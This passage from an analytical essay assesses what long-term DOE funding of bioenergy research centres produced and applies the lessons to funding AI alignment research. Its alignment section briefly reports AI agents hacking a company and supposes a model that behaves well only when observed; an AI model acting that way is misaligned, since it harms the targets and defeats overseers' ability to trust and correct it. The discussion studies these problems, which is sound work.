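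All six came from BESC or GLBRC. JBEI's seven companies went into chemicals, crop genetics, solvents, laboratory machines and software. None set out to sell fuel, although JBEI had worked on replacements for petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the start.

A small company has good reason to avoid making fuel. If it rents a 100,000-litre tank, makes 50 grams of product per litre and runs 50 batches a year, it produces 250 tonnes. At about 80 cents a kilogram, roughly the wholesale price of petrol, that would bring in $200,000 a year, hardly enough to pay the operators. A specialty chemical at $10 a kilogram would bring in $2.5 million from the same tank. Keasling had seen this at Amyris, a company he co-founded in 2003. Amyris planned to make diesel from cane sugar, moved into cosmetic ingredients when the diesel cost too much, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

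### Why a licence count says little about use

The centres had 361 "licenses/options" by July 2025, according to an earlier edition of the DOE Bioenergy Research Centers' overview. Because the figure combines licenses and options, a company that takes an option on an enzyme, tests it for six months and drops it counts the same as one that builds a factory around the enzyme.

A licence may also reflect the centre's own activity more than outside demand. DOE's 2018 retrospective lists six companies that licensed GLBRC technology, and four of them are GLBRC start-ups, so founding one company can raise both the start-up count and the licence count. BESC's licensees include Kerafast, which sells antibodies and other materials to laboratories, and Forage Genetics, whose main business is alfalfa seed for cattle feed. Their licences may well have led to sales of products other than fuel.

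The total also includes old licences. The three companies DOE named as JBEI licensees were DuPont, Novozymes and POET. DuPont and POET later stopped making cellulosic ethanol, and presumably stopped using whatever they had licensed for it. The 2018 document that records Hyrax's closure still lists the company as a GLBRC licensee.

GLBRC's figures have the same weakness. Out of 255 inventions, its partners have licensed "dozens" of patents, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Bioenergy Research Centers mark discovery milestone*. A licensing officer there describes strong interest from the bioenergy industry but names no product on sale. Several of the highlighted inventions, such as organic fungicides and plant-based medicines, are not for bioenergy.

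Royalties would be more informative, because a company pays them only when it sells something. Under JBEI's rules, the institute starts to collect its 60% share from an invention it has paid to patent once a licence has earned more than $200,000 net. The number of licences above that threshold would be a rough count of commercial successes, but it does not seem to be public.

### Is 29 start-ups a poor return?

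DOE has spent roughly $1.6 to $1.75 billion on the centres, or $55 to $60 million for each start-up. That seems high for companies whose products are mostly small and whose survival is uncertain.

The centres' rate of start-ups per dollar is about normal for academic research. In the years around 2020, American universities reported roughly 1,000 start-ups a year on research spending of $70 billion to $90 billion, or one for every $70 million to $90 million. The centres did slightly better, but the margin is too small to mean much, since universities differ in what they count and much of their research has no commercial aim. JBEI made a stronger claim in 2015, that it produced at least as many disclosures, licences and start-ups per dollar as the top three American universities. The case study doesn't name the universities or give the figures.

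Defenders of the centres can also reply that the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) never asked them to start companies. One measure of success in DOE's 2016 funding call was whether a centre's basic research would "de-risk more applied research", meaning remove uncertainties that would stop a company from investing. DOE expected industry to adopt "some" of the technologies and set no target for start-ups. Much of the work that lowers risk never produces a licence or a start-up. CABBI gives away its BioSTEAM software, which anyone planning a refinery can use to find the expensive step before building it. CBI released the genomes of more than 200 industrial *Clostridia* together with the Joint Genome Institute and LanzaTech, a company that uses such bacteria to ferment waste gases.

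People also carry results into companies when they take jobs there. By 2017, more than 970 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers had left the centres for other jobs. A quarter of those from GLBRC went into industry, as did 40% of those from JBEI and 45% of those from BESC. Depending on how many came from each centre, between about 240 and 440 people went into industry, probably far more than the 15 start-ups of that decade employed.

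The defence is right about what the 2016 call required, but it is harder to reconcile with how the centres present themselves. CABBI describes commercial deployment as one of its fundamental objectives. *Delivering Advanced Biofuels & Bioproducts to the Marketplace*, the four centres' joint overview, includes a count of start-ups. Since the programme advertises its start-ups, it is fair to ask what happened to them.

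The claim that the centres lowered risk can be tested against how companies behave. If the centres had made cellulosic fuel a much safer investment, companies should by now be spending their own money on refineries that use the centres' crops, solvents or microbes. There is little sign of that, so the critics have the stronger case on fuel, although cheap oil and the blending limit would have discouraged investors however good the science was. The evidence is better for research tools, where TeselaGen has a product on sale and Ansa has attracted private money.

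## Judging what long funding bought that short awards could not

In their first ten years the three original centres published 2,696 peer-reviewed papers, disclosed 619 inventions, obtained 101 patents and launched 14 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, though the department's list of companies from that decade has 15. By July 2025 the DOE Bioenergy Research Centers reported 5,303 papers, 1,030 invention disclosures, 332 patents and 27 companies. In May 2026 they reported 29 companies but gave no new totals for papers or patents.

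### What each paper and patent cost

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Office of Science's Bioenergy Research Centers* (2015) puts DOE's commitment for the first decade at $793.5 million. Each centre received $10 million to start up and about $25 million a year, and the 2009 economic stimulus law added $13.5 million in total. The commitment was $43.5 million more than the five-year awards alone. DOE does not seem to have published a total for the years since, but the size of the awards implies $775 million to $880 million for fiscal 2018 to 2025.

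| Output | Number, 2007–2017 | Cost of each | Number, 2018 to July 2025 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,696 | $294,000 | 2,607 | $297,000–$338,000 |
| Invention disclosures | 619 | $1.3 million | 411 | $1.9–2.1 million |
| Patents | 101 | $7.9 million | 231 | $3.4–3.8 million |
| Licences or options | 199 | $4.0 million | 162 | $4.8–5.4 million |
| Start-ups | 14 | $57 million | 13 | $60–68 million |

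The numbers for the later period are the July 2025 totals minus the 2017 totals. Each cost is the whole budget divided by a single kind of output, so the rows cannot be meaningfully added together. The dollars are not adjusted for inflation.

The cost per paper hardly changed, so after inflation it fell a little. The cost per patent seems to have fallen by more than half, mostly because patents take years to be granted and many of those granted after 2017 protect inventions from the first decade. Disclosures are the earliest sign of an invention, and the cost per disclosure rose by about half, or more. Either the centres were inventing less for their money or their scientists had become choosier about what to disclose, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

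The ratios also understate the cost of each paper, because they leave out the sequencing that the Joint Genome Institute did for the centres and count papers partly paid for by other funders as entirely the centres' own. They do not adjust for quality either, so a paper in *Science* on zip-lignin counts the same as a short note on a laboratory method.

Even if all the figures were exact, a cost of about $300,000 a paper would mean little without an estimate of what the same scientists would have published with other money. If they would have written half the papers anyway, each extra paper cost about $600,000.

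In a 2011 study, the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated how much ordinary medical grants increased researchers' output. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, scores applications and mostly funds those above a line. Jacob and Lefgren compared applicants just above the line with those just below it, who should be nearly identical. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Most unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and kept publishing. Dividing NIH's budget by its number of papers would not show how little the grants added, and the method has the same flaw when applied to the bioenergy centres.

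### Smaller awards from the same programme

The natural comparison is with BER's other grants for bioenergy crop research. In its 2024 call for work on crop productivity, DOE offered awards of $1 million to $3 million a year for up to five years. It expected to make 5 to 15 awards totalling $75 million, about half of what one centre can receive over its present term. Teams could study sorghum, miscanthus, switchgrass and oilseeds such as camelina, and DOE encouraged field research.

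A team on one of these awards can therefore plan as far ahead as a centre can under a single award. If a centre did better than a group of these teams, the likely reasons would be its size, its mix of disciplines or its better chance of renewal.

Nobody seems to have compared what the centres produced with what shorter awards produced. The comparison would take some care, because DOE does not let its national laboratories lead these smaller projects, and national laboratories lead two of the four centres. The 2024 awards are also too recent to have produced much. The plant genomics grants that DOE and the Department of Agriculture began making jointly in 2006 match the centres' period better. DOE's public research database already lists many papers by award, so an analyst could count the papers from each kind of funding and how often other scientists cited them.

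Such a count would still mix the effect of the funding with the quality of the researchers. DOE chose its centres in 2007 and 2017 from competing bids by strong institutions, and a strong group would probably have done well on smaller grants too.

### The Energy Biosciences Institute

A second comparison is the industry-funded Energy Biosciences Institute. The oil company BP promised $500 million to create it in February 2007, four months before DOE chose its centres. The University of California, Berkeley, would lead it, with the University of Illinois and Berkeley Lab as partners. The institute would study fuel from plants, better ways to get oil out of existing reservoirs, and ways to keep carbon out of the air, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil giant primes the biofuel pump with $500 million*.

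BP set aside $350 million of its Energy Biosciences Institute funding for academic research over ten years. That $35 million a year was more than DOE gave any of its centres. The institute described itself as "mission-oriented but long view", and most of its research groups worked in one place alongside BP's own scientists. It has an unusually close overlap with the DOE programme, since Berkeley Lab and Illinois each lead a DOE centre.

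The BP-funded institute had published nearly 500 papers by about 2012. If BP had spent $140 million to $175 million by then, each paper cost $280,000 to $350,000, about the same as a paper from the DOE centres. This comparison is weak evidence because cost per paper is a crude measure and the spending figure is a guess based on the yearly average.

In December 2014 BP announced that it was pulling out of much of the work. It withdrew $75 million of the $500 million, according to Investigate Midwest. The institute's director, Chris Somerville, said that the cellulosic work, more than half of its research, would "be phased out in a timely manner". *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (IPBiz, 2015) reprints a *California Magazine* report that BP used a contract option to cut almost a third of its funding for 2015 and more in the next two years, with nearly $100 million of the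 academic money still unspent. If both figures are right, the institute kept about a quarter of the money it had expected for its last three years.

The magazine estimated that about 150 researchers, students and support staff would lose their jobs. About 15 postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley would not finish their projects. Christopher Rao, who led a group at Illinois, told Investigate Midwest that the decision came just as his team was planning pilot-scale demonstrations of two technologies, which would have shown BP the results of its funding. He blamed the fall in oil prices and BP's weak finances after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP cited a "challenging external business environment" and said it still saw value in the technology.

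The same fall in oil prices had no visible effect on the DOE centres. Each received $25 million in 2015, and a year later DOE was planning to spend more. So a five-year award, subject to a yearly vote in Congress, turned out steadier than a company's ten-year promise. The length of an agreement matters less than whether the funder can leave, and whether it still wants the research when conditions change. BP wanted cellulosic fuel partly as a business, which cheap oil ruined.

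This comparison has one case on each side, and BP was in unusual trouble. DOE's steadiness also has limits, as the 2025 plan to shrink the teams showed.

Some of the institute's work survived because other funders took it up. The Illinois miscanthus plots date from the BP years, and BP announced its cuts before the 2016 and 2021 sampling that showed soil carbon rising and then falling. Without later funding from other sources, the plots would have given a misleading result or none. The Energy Biosciences Institute itself outlasted BP's sponsorship by changing its subject. It now offers companies access to all three institutions under one contract, and Shell has used it for long-range research on energy storage, new materials and uses for natural gas.

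### What studies of grant design have found

The best-known evidence that the terms of a grant affect science comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants.

A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years, and a scientist who does not deliver is likely to lose it. Hughes appoints a person, usually for five years, and lets that person change subject. Its first review is lenient, its reviewers give detailed advice, and anyone it drops gets two more years of money to wind down. Hughes's approach matches a theory by Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, in which people try untested ideas when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards success much later. This arrangement works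 best if the funder can commit in advance not to stop after a poor start, even when stopping would by then look sensible. BP's contract allowed it to stop after a poor start.

Hughes picks people who are already outstanding, so a plain comparison would credit the foundation with talent it had merely found. Azoulay and colleagues dealt with this in steps:

1. They took 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 and, as a comparison group, 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young scientists in the same fields.
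2. They estimated how likely each person was to win a Hughes appointment, given their sex, field, degree, NIH money and number of highly cited papers.
3. They dropped 49 people who had no close match, which left 69 investigators and 348 others.
4. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled Hughes investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, including 55% more among the most cited 5% and 97% more among the most cited 1%. They had more failures as well, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than the least cited work of their earlier careers, which is hard to explain if Hughes had only picked future stars. They also moved further from their old topics.

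For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five years. A review in the third year of a five-year award could therefore miss a benefit that appears later.

The jury may still have spotted scientists who were about to branch out anyway, although universities nominate the candidates and scientists cannot put themselves forward. A larger problem is that the study measures the combined effect of long terms, freedom, generous money and good advice, and cannot separate them. Hughes investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The economists also doubt that the scheme would work as well for scientists of more ordinary talent.

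The bioenergy centres share only some features of Hughes funding. They have long terms and ample money, but outside reviewers examined each centre every year, and the centres reported progress against scheduled goals. A project leader inside a centre may therefore feel less free than a Hughes investigator. The study supports patience with individual scientists, and its support for large centres is only indirect.

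Newer work suggests that length alone does rather little. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham reported in 2023 on a national survey in which they offered American academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and duration. Randomizing the terms removes the selection problem, but the answers show only what people say they would do. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, slightly more willing to take risks. Larger grants and longer grants both made researchers slightly less concerned with speed. Researchers would give up very little money for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners work.

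Research on team size is often used against big centres. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored each one by whether later work cited it alone or together with the earlier work it built on. Small teams more often produced work that displaced its predecessors, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when the same person moved between small and large teams, so it does not come only from who chooses which team. Critics have shown that gaps in citation databases can distort the scores.

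The study measures team size by authors per paper, though, and the hundreds of people at GLBRC publish in groups of ordinary size. Its warning therefore applies to projects inside a centre that need everyone to agree, such as CABBI's work to take cane from field to fermenter. That project had many existing techniques to combine and little need to overturn them.

The closest match to the DOE programme is in Denmark, where a national foundation has long funded centres of excellence for up to ten years. Carter Bloch, Jesper Schneider and Thomas Sinkjær found in 2016 that the citation performance of these centres rose with size up to a point and then levelled off or fell. Over the ten years, performance declined at the largest centres and improved in the smaller half. The study covered only funded centres, so it does not show what the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants. Most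 of the American centres are far larger than the Danish ones, so the pattern among the largest Danish centres is a reason for concern.

### Few independent reviews

Few independent judgments of the DOE centres exist, and most concern management. The Inspector General's auditors spent more than a year on their 2015 report and visited all three centres. They checked 300 hand-picked transactions, worth nearly $21 million, out of more than 148,000. Their main finding was that Oak Ridge had charged BESC $303,796, about a third of the cost of an animal research oversight committee that other programmes also used. They also questioned $2,275 in travel costs, and DOE recovered $405 that GLBRC had spent on alcohol. Otherwise they found nothing to suggest that the programme was badly run.

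Auditors from the DOE Office of Inspector General did not assess whether the science was worth $793.5 million, and would have had trouble doing so. In a paragraph on their methods, they noted that eight years after the program began, the Office of Science "had not established performance measures for the Centers".

The same auditors had been able to judge a neighbouring programme by its results. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Department of Energy's Financial Assistance* (2013) examined the aid that DOE's applied side gave companies building biorefineries. It found that DOE had not met its goals for that programme after more than seven years and about $603 million. Missed goals are embarrassing, but they give Congress something to act on, and the centres had no comparable goals.

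BER's scientific advisory body, BERAC, also sends a visiting committee about every three years. BERAC (2011) asked the first committee that covered the centres to examine how officials created and managed the research portfolio, and the second committee had the same task. The second committee's 16 scientists, six of whom held DOE funding at the time, met for three days in July 2014 (BERAC, 2014). They had a whole division to review, and about two pages of their report covered the centres. In the next round, BERAC (2017) asked for better evidence that the programmes served BER's long-term goals, which is close to the question the auditors could not answer.

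Allison's *Report to the Biological and Environmental Research Advisory Committee (BERAC)* summarised the July 2021 visit, held by video. The committee rated the processes for reviewing and monitoring projects "good to excellent across the board" and praised the many high-impact results. BER funded 11 of the committee's 16 members, so their praise deserves some discount, though they may well have been fair. When one office pays for much of the work in a field, it is difficult to find 16 experts with no stake in it, and a committee from outside the field would know less.

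The National Academies urged DOE in 2006 to move towards mission-based institutes, but do not seem to have evaluated the centres since. Slater and colleagues, who worked for the centres, wrote the fullest account of the first seven years. DOE's yearly outside reviewers must know more about the science than anyone who has published an opinion. Releasing their reports, even with names and unpublished results removed, would be the easiest way to improve the public record.

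### Which claimed benefits hold up

There is good evidence that multi-year experiments needed continued funding, whatever its source. A three-year grant would have missed both the decline in yields as switchgrass and miscanthus aged and the soil carbon that built up under miscanthus and then mostly disappeared. Had the trials ended early, the published results would have overstated the crops' yields and soil carbon benefits.

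The field results depended much more on the length of funding than on its size, and did not necessarily require a large centre. The National Science Foundation has supported long-term ecology at the same Michigan station since the late 1980s, through renewable six-year grants of roughly $1 million a year. The Illinois plots passed from one funder to another. A funder that wanted only the field results could have had them for a small part of a centre's budget if it had kept the plots going for 15 years.

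Long funding plausibly helped the centres integrate the steps of biofuel production in ways short awards could not. JBEI's chemists used its cost models to identify which property of the solvent to change, and they changed it within five years. Wilkerson and Ralph met at a GLBRC retreat and made a new kind of poplar. BESC combined its altered switchgrass with its altered microbe in the same tank.

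But these examples come from people the centres paid, and nobody has counted similar collaborations among scientists on separate grants. Ralph also worked with Belgian and French groups on a different poplar, despite the distance and separate funders. Nor did having everyone in one organisation guarantee the next step. GLBRC had field stations and agronomists, yet ten years after the zip-lignin paper there seems to have been no field trial of the trees. Integration probably helped, but it is unclear how much, and the missing trial suggests it helped less than the centres claim.

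Long funding plausibly gave the centers more freedom to change direction than short awards would have. DOE's terms let a director close a project and move the money without a new competition. A group at CBI could spend years rebuilding a microbe's metabolism, find that ethanol did not increase, and carry on. The Hughes study supports the general mechanism, at least for gifted individuals.

There is no public list of the work the centres abandoned, which would be the direct evidence. The largest change in direction, away from ethanol, came from DOE's 2016 call and not from a director. Scientists on short grants also change course, though at their own risk. Azoulay and colleagues describe how Mario Capecchi, a geneticist in Utah, proposed three projects to NIH in 1980. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost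 all his effort into the third and shared a Nobel prize in 2007. He wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed within the term of the grant. NIH funded the discovery but gave him strong reasons not to attempt it, and nobody knows how many other scientists followed similar advice.

The DOE Bioenergy Research Centers' training record does not show an advantage over short awards. The centers report training more than 4,000 postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, but ordinary grants also pay for students. If DOE had spent $1.6 billion on grants of $1 million, it could have made 1,600 of them. At two or three trainees per grant, a modest assumption, they would have trained 3,200 to 4,800 people.

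The centres could argue that their trainees learn more because plant biologists there sit in meetings with engineers. That may be true, and a survey of former students could support it. The evidence from medicine is ambiguous. The 73 Hughes investigators trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, about 1.1 each, against 0.2 for each scientist in the comparison group. But Azoulay and colleagues think that talented students may seek out Hughes laboratories, in which case the funding attracted good people and did not make them better. Well-funded bioenergy centres could attract talented students in the same way.

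### What the centres may have crowded out

Seven renewals without a rejection are too few to prove that the centres were entrenched, though they suggest it. Hughes ended 15.5% of its appointments at the first review and 28% of those that reached the second. If DOE had been as strict as Hughes was at the first review, there would still have been almost a one-in-three chance of all seven renewals being approved.

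The more persuasive argument is that DOE would lose a lot by refusing to renew a centre. Hughes can drop one scientist in six and continue the rest of its programme. If DOE dropped one centre, it would lose a quarter of the programme, along with field plots, engineered strains and several hundred jobs, many of them in one member of Congress's district. Officials facing that choice will look hard for reasons to renew. A funder with 60 medium-sized awards can let ten lapse every few years without attracting much attention, and learns something about its own judgment each time.

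At full size the four centres cost $120 million a year, enough to pay for those 60 awards at $2 million each. Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found in 2013 that research impact among Canadian university scientists rose more slowly than grant size, so large grants bought less impact per dollar. They did not correct for differences between the winners of large and small grants. The correction would probably strengthen their result, because better scientists tend to get larger grants, which should make large grants look more productive than they are.

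Sixty awards would have funded more separate ideas, with more chances of a surprising result, but not BESC's line for testing a thousand plant samples a week or a solvent process that chemists, engineers and yeast specialists redesigned together. DOE has funded both kinds of work in the same field for almost twenty years, but it has never publicly justified how it divides the money between them.

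DOE could find out more at little cost by comparing the scientists who joined a centre in 2007 or 2017 with colleagues of similar age and record who held ordinary BER grants in the same years. The Hughes study shows how to match them, and an analyst could follow both groups' papers, patents and students for a decade after each competition. The losing bidders of 2016 would make an even better comparison, since outside reviewers scored them against the same criteria as the winners. DOE has their names but has never said how many there were.

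## Designing long-term funding for open-ended alignment research

DOE's record is useful to any funder of open-ended research, where nobody can specify the useful results when the award is made. Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, now face the choices DOE faced in 2006. The large AI companies do much of this research themselves. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes do the rest, mostly with philanthropic money, and they have far more of that money in 2026 than before.

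### Who pays, and for how long

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder by a wide margin. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the recruitment of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than three times what DOE paid all four bioenergy centres in 2023.

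Coefficient Giving's biggest safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit to June 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well the nonprofit hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

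*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled from public information, estimates what the other funders give. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. By these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 total. The figures are rough because some money appears under two funders. They also cover AI safety in general, including policy work.

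The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may soon join them as a large new funder. It owns 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It promised to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on health, jobs, community programmes and AI risks. The bulletin's guess for AI safety is $250 million. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience, without giving a time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million in total.

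Government money comes in smaller grants. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition that included British and Canadian government bodies, charities and AI companies. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, by which time the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and said its money would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The average award was roughly £450,000, or about $600,000.

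The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's teams work on category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) and the social side of deploying such systems. Of the British schemes, it looks most like a bioenergy centre, because one programme funds several disciplines that depend on each other's results.

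In 2026, the foundation Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for projects lasting one to three years. Companies offer smaller and shorter support. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces grants of up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service.

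| Award | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, mentoring and help with computing | Under 5 months |
| Schmidt Sciences, smaller tier | Up to $1 million | 1–3 years |
| Schmidt Sciences, larger tier | $1 million to more than $5 million | 1–3 years |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory | Over $70 million | 2 years |
| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years |

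Awards have become much bigger but not longer. Redwood will receive more than $35 million a year for two years, while each bioenergy centre got $27.5 million in 2023 under a five-year award.

Most of the complaints that researchers have published are about something other than grant length. Resolution complains about the gap in capital between nonprofits and AI companies. AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports a change to the fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project. After feedback from applicants, AISI stopped holding back payment until a project was finished and began paying monthly in arrears. Coefficient Giving says it has too few staff to make all the grants it would like to. The Alignment Project is the clearest case of instability. When AISI announced the first 60 awards, it said that the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August,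 AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. A university group that had spent the spring preparing a bid lost its work.

The case for longer terms therefore has to rest mainly on how alignment work proceeds and on evidence from other fields.

### What sets the pace of the work

Some alignment research is quick by nature. When a new model comes out, researchers look for ways to make it misbehave, and their findings matter most until its successor arrives. Accident investigations are also urgent. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Short awards suit this work if funders decide quickly. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a timetable in which applicants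 would wait eight to ten weeks after the deadline for an answer. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

Other work can move only as fast as researchers learn a new subject. One Alignment Project award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of self-interested parties. They and their colleagues want to apply this to AI systems, including what a system should be built to remember or forget. Another went to the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. Today's training methods produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford group has a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution,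 and will test whether that makes training easier to steer. In both cases, outside experts have to learn what matters in AI before their tools become useful, and a one-year grant could end around then.

How long a study of AI models takes can depend on how often companies release new ones. A researcher may find, for example, that a model behaves well only when it seems to be under observation. To learn whether the fault is a quirk of that model or a product of the way companies train models, someone has to run the same tests on several generations of its successors and keep the old models for comparison. At the present rate of releases, that takes perhaps two or three years, which is still much less than a poplar plantation needs.

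Shared tools, such as test suites and public datasets, need modest but steady funding. A test suite that nobody updates is soon useless, because models become too capable for it or its questions end up in their training data.

The benefits of training people come last. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were running on the side. It grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes as one of its most important grantees. The funder chose this example after it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants succeed, but it does show that a funder might wait years to learn whether one has worked.

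| Kind of work | What sets the pace | Award that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a new model, accident investigations | The next release | Months to 2 years, decided within weeks |
| Theory | How fast people learn a second field and check each other's ideas | 3 to 5 years |
| Comparisons across model generations | Several releases | 3 to 5 years |
| Shared tools | Upkeep | Continuous, at a low level |
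| Training | Careers | 5 years or more |

The terms in the last column are judgments; no study has tested them on alignment researchers.

### Where the bioenergy comparison breaks down

The best evidence for long funding at the bioenergy centres came from crops, because researchers had to keep plots for more than a decade to learn that grass yields fall with age. That evidence does not apply to alignment research, where a team can retrain a small model and see the result overnight. But some of the centres' long projects did not depend on growing seasons. Oak Ridge's scientists spent fifteen years on a microbe that grows in hours, because each obstacle they removed exposed another one. Hiring is slow as well. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". The comparison therefore supports steady jobs and long lines of research, but gives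 no reason to lengthen experiments.

The lack of a way to measure progress is more serious. Berkeley's engineers could use a model to calculate that the price of their solvent mattered more than recycling it, and the chemists changed the solvent. Alignment teams have no equivalent model for working out which failure matters most or how close they are to a safe system. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares building the most advanced AI to "alchemy more than a mature science".

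One reply is that DOE also had no standard measure for judging its centres. That is a reason not to hold alignment research to a stricter test, but it is a weak reason to fund the research.

A better reply is that partial measures exist. One team can train a model to have a hidden fault and challenge others to find it without telling them what it is. The organisers then record how many teams succeed, how long they take and how often they report faults that are not there. Schmidt Sciences rejects proposals for new tests that lack an argument for the tests' validity. Applicants have to explain why the test measures what its name implies, whether a good score predicts behaviour elsewhere, and whether the test still works once developers train models to pass it. The main uncertainty is whether planted faults resemble the ones that arise unplanned. If planted faults are easier to find, the exercise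 can rank methods but cannot show whether the best one is good enough.

Access to AI models is scarcer for alignment researchers than sequencing ever was for the centres. DOE owned the Joint Genome Institute and could give its researchers a share of the machines. The most capable AI models belong to companies, which are also the subject of much of the research. OpenAI's fellows receive credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, so they can see how a model responds but not how OpenAI trained it.

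Money solves some of this, because a funder can pay for the computing researchers need to study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A funder needs bargaining power to get access to the leading closed models, and a government has more of it than a professor. AISI, for example, offers its own staff priority access to top models. A shared facility could negotiate once for every grantee, though a company could still withdraw its consent after an embarrassing result.

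Then there is speed. AI capability changes within months, and many people in the field think that the decisive period is close. Resolution believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive within a few years. A five-year plan could then deliver its answer too late. The cost of waiting is easy to work out. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that events make a given line of work worthless. A result that arrives in year five instead of year two has to be worth

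1 / (1 − h)³

times as much to justify the wait. At a 10% yearly chance the factor is about 1.4, at 20% it is 2, and at 40% it is 4.6. Funders who disagree about long projects are often disagreeing about *h*.

But a five-year award can produce useful results before it ends. Berkeley's first cost model of its solvent process came out about three years after the centre opened, and the centre kept publishing. If AI changes completely in the second year, a fixed plan will be out of date, but a team whose director can redirect the money will still have three years of funding and will already work well together. Coefficient Giving, which has a team planning for the chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years, also thinks that most of its work is worth doing if transformative AI takes much longer.

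The last objection would have made little sense in 2007, but AI systems can increasingly do some of the research themselves, and Resolution bases its plan on this. It argues that they can already make real progress on theory, where a proof is either valid or not, while experimenters who chase a score can easily fool themselves.

If Resolution is right, a budget drawn up in 2026 will have too much money for salaries and too little for computing by 2029, and doctoral students may train for work that machines have taken over. Funders can respond by leaving the division between people and computing open. Someone will still have to judge whether a valid proof's assumptions hold for a real system, which probably takes the kind of experience that long awards build. No one knows how many people with that experience the field will need.

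### Terms, centres and reviews

The comparison supports combining long commitments to a few teams with quick, short awards. Five years is a reasonable term for the long commitments if the funder has only one chance to end them, after a review at the end of year three. In the Hughes study of medical scientists, the benefit appeared only after four or five years. The year-three reviewers should therefore ask whether the work is sound and whether the team has dropped what failed, and pay little attention to the number of papers.

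DOE began with three centres and let two of them approach the same problem from opposite directions. The case for this is stronger in alignment, where people disagree about what the problem is. One centre might assume that future systems will resemble today's language models and study how these go wrong. A second could look for guarantees that hold for any design. The third might assume that some systems will be untrustworthy and work out how to use them safely, an approach called AI control, which Redwood helped to pioneer. OpenAI sees value in supporting research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

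None of these alignment centres needs hundreds of people. The bioenergy centres were large because they had to cover crops, enzymes, microbes and refinery design, while an alignment team of ten can include theorists, experimenters and engineers. Most of the advantages DOE claimed for size do not apply to alignment research. Size does help with computing, but centres can share computing resources.

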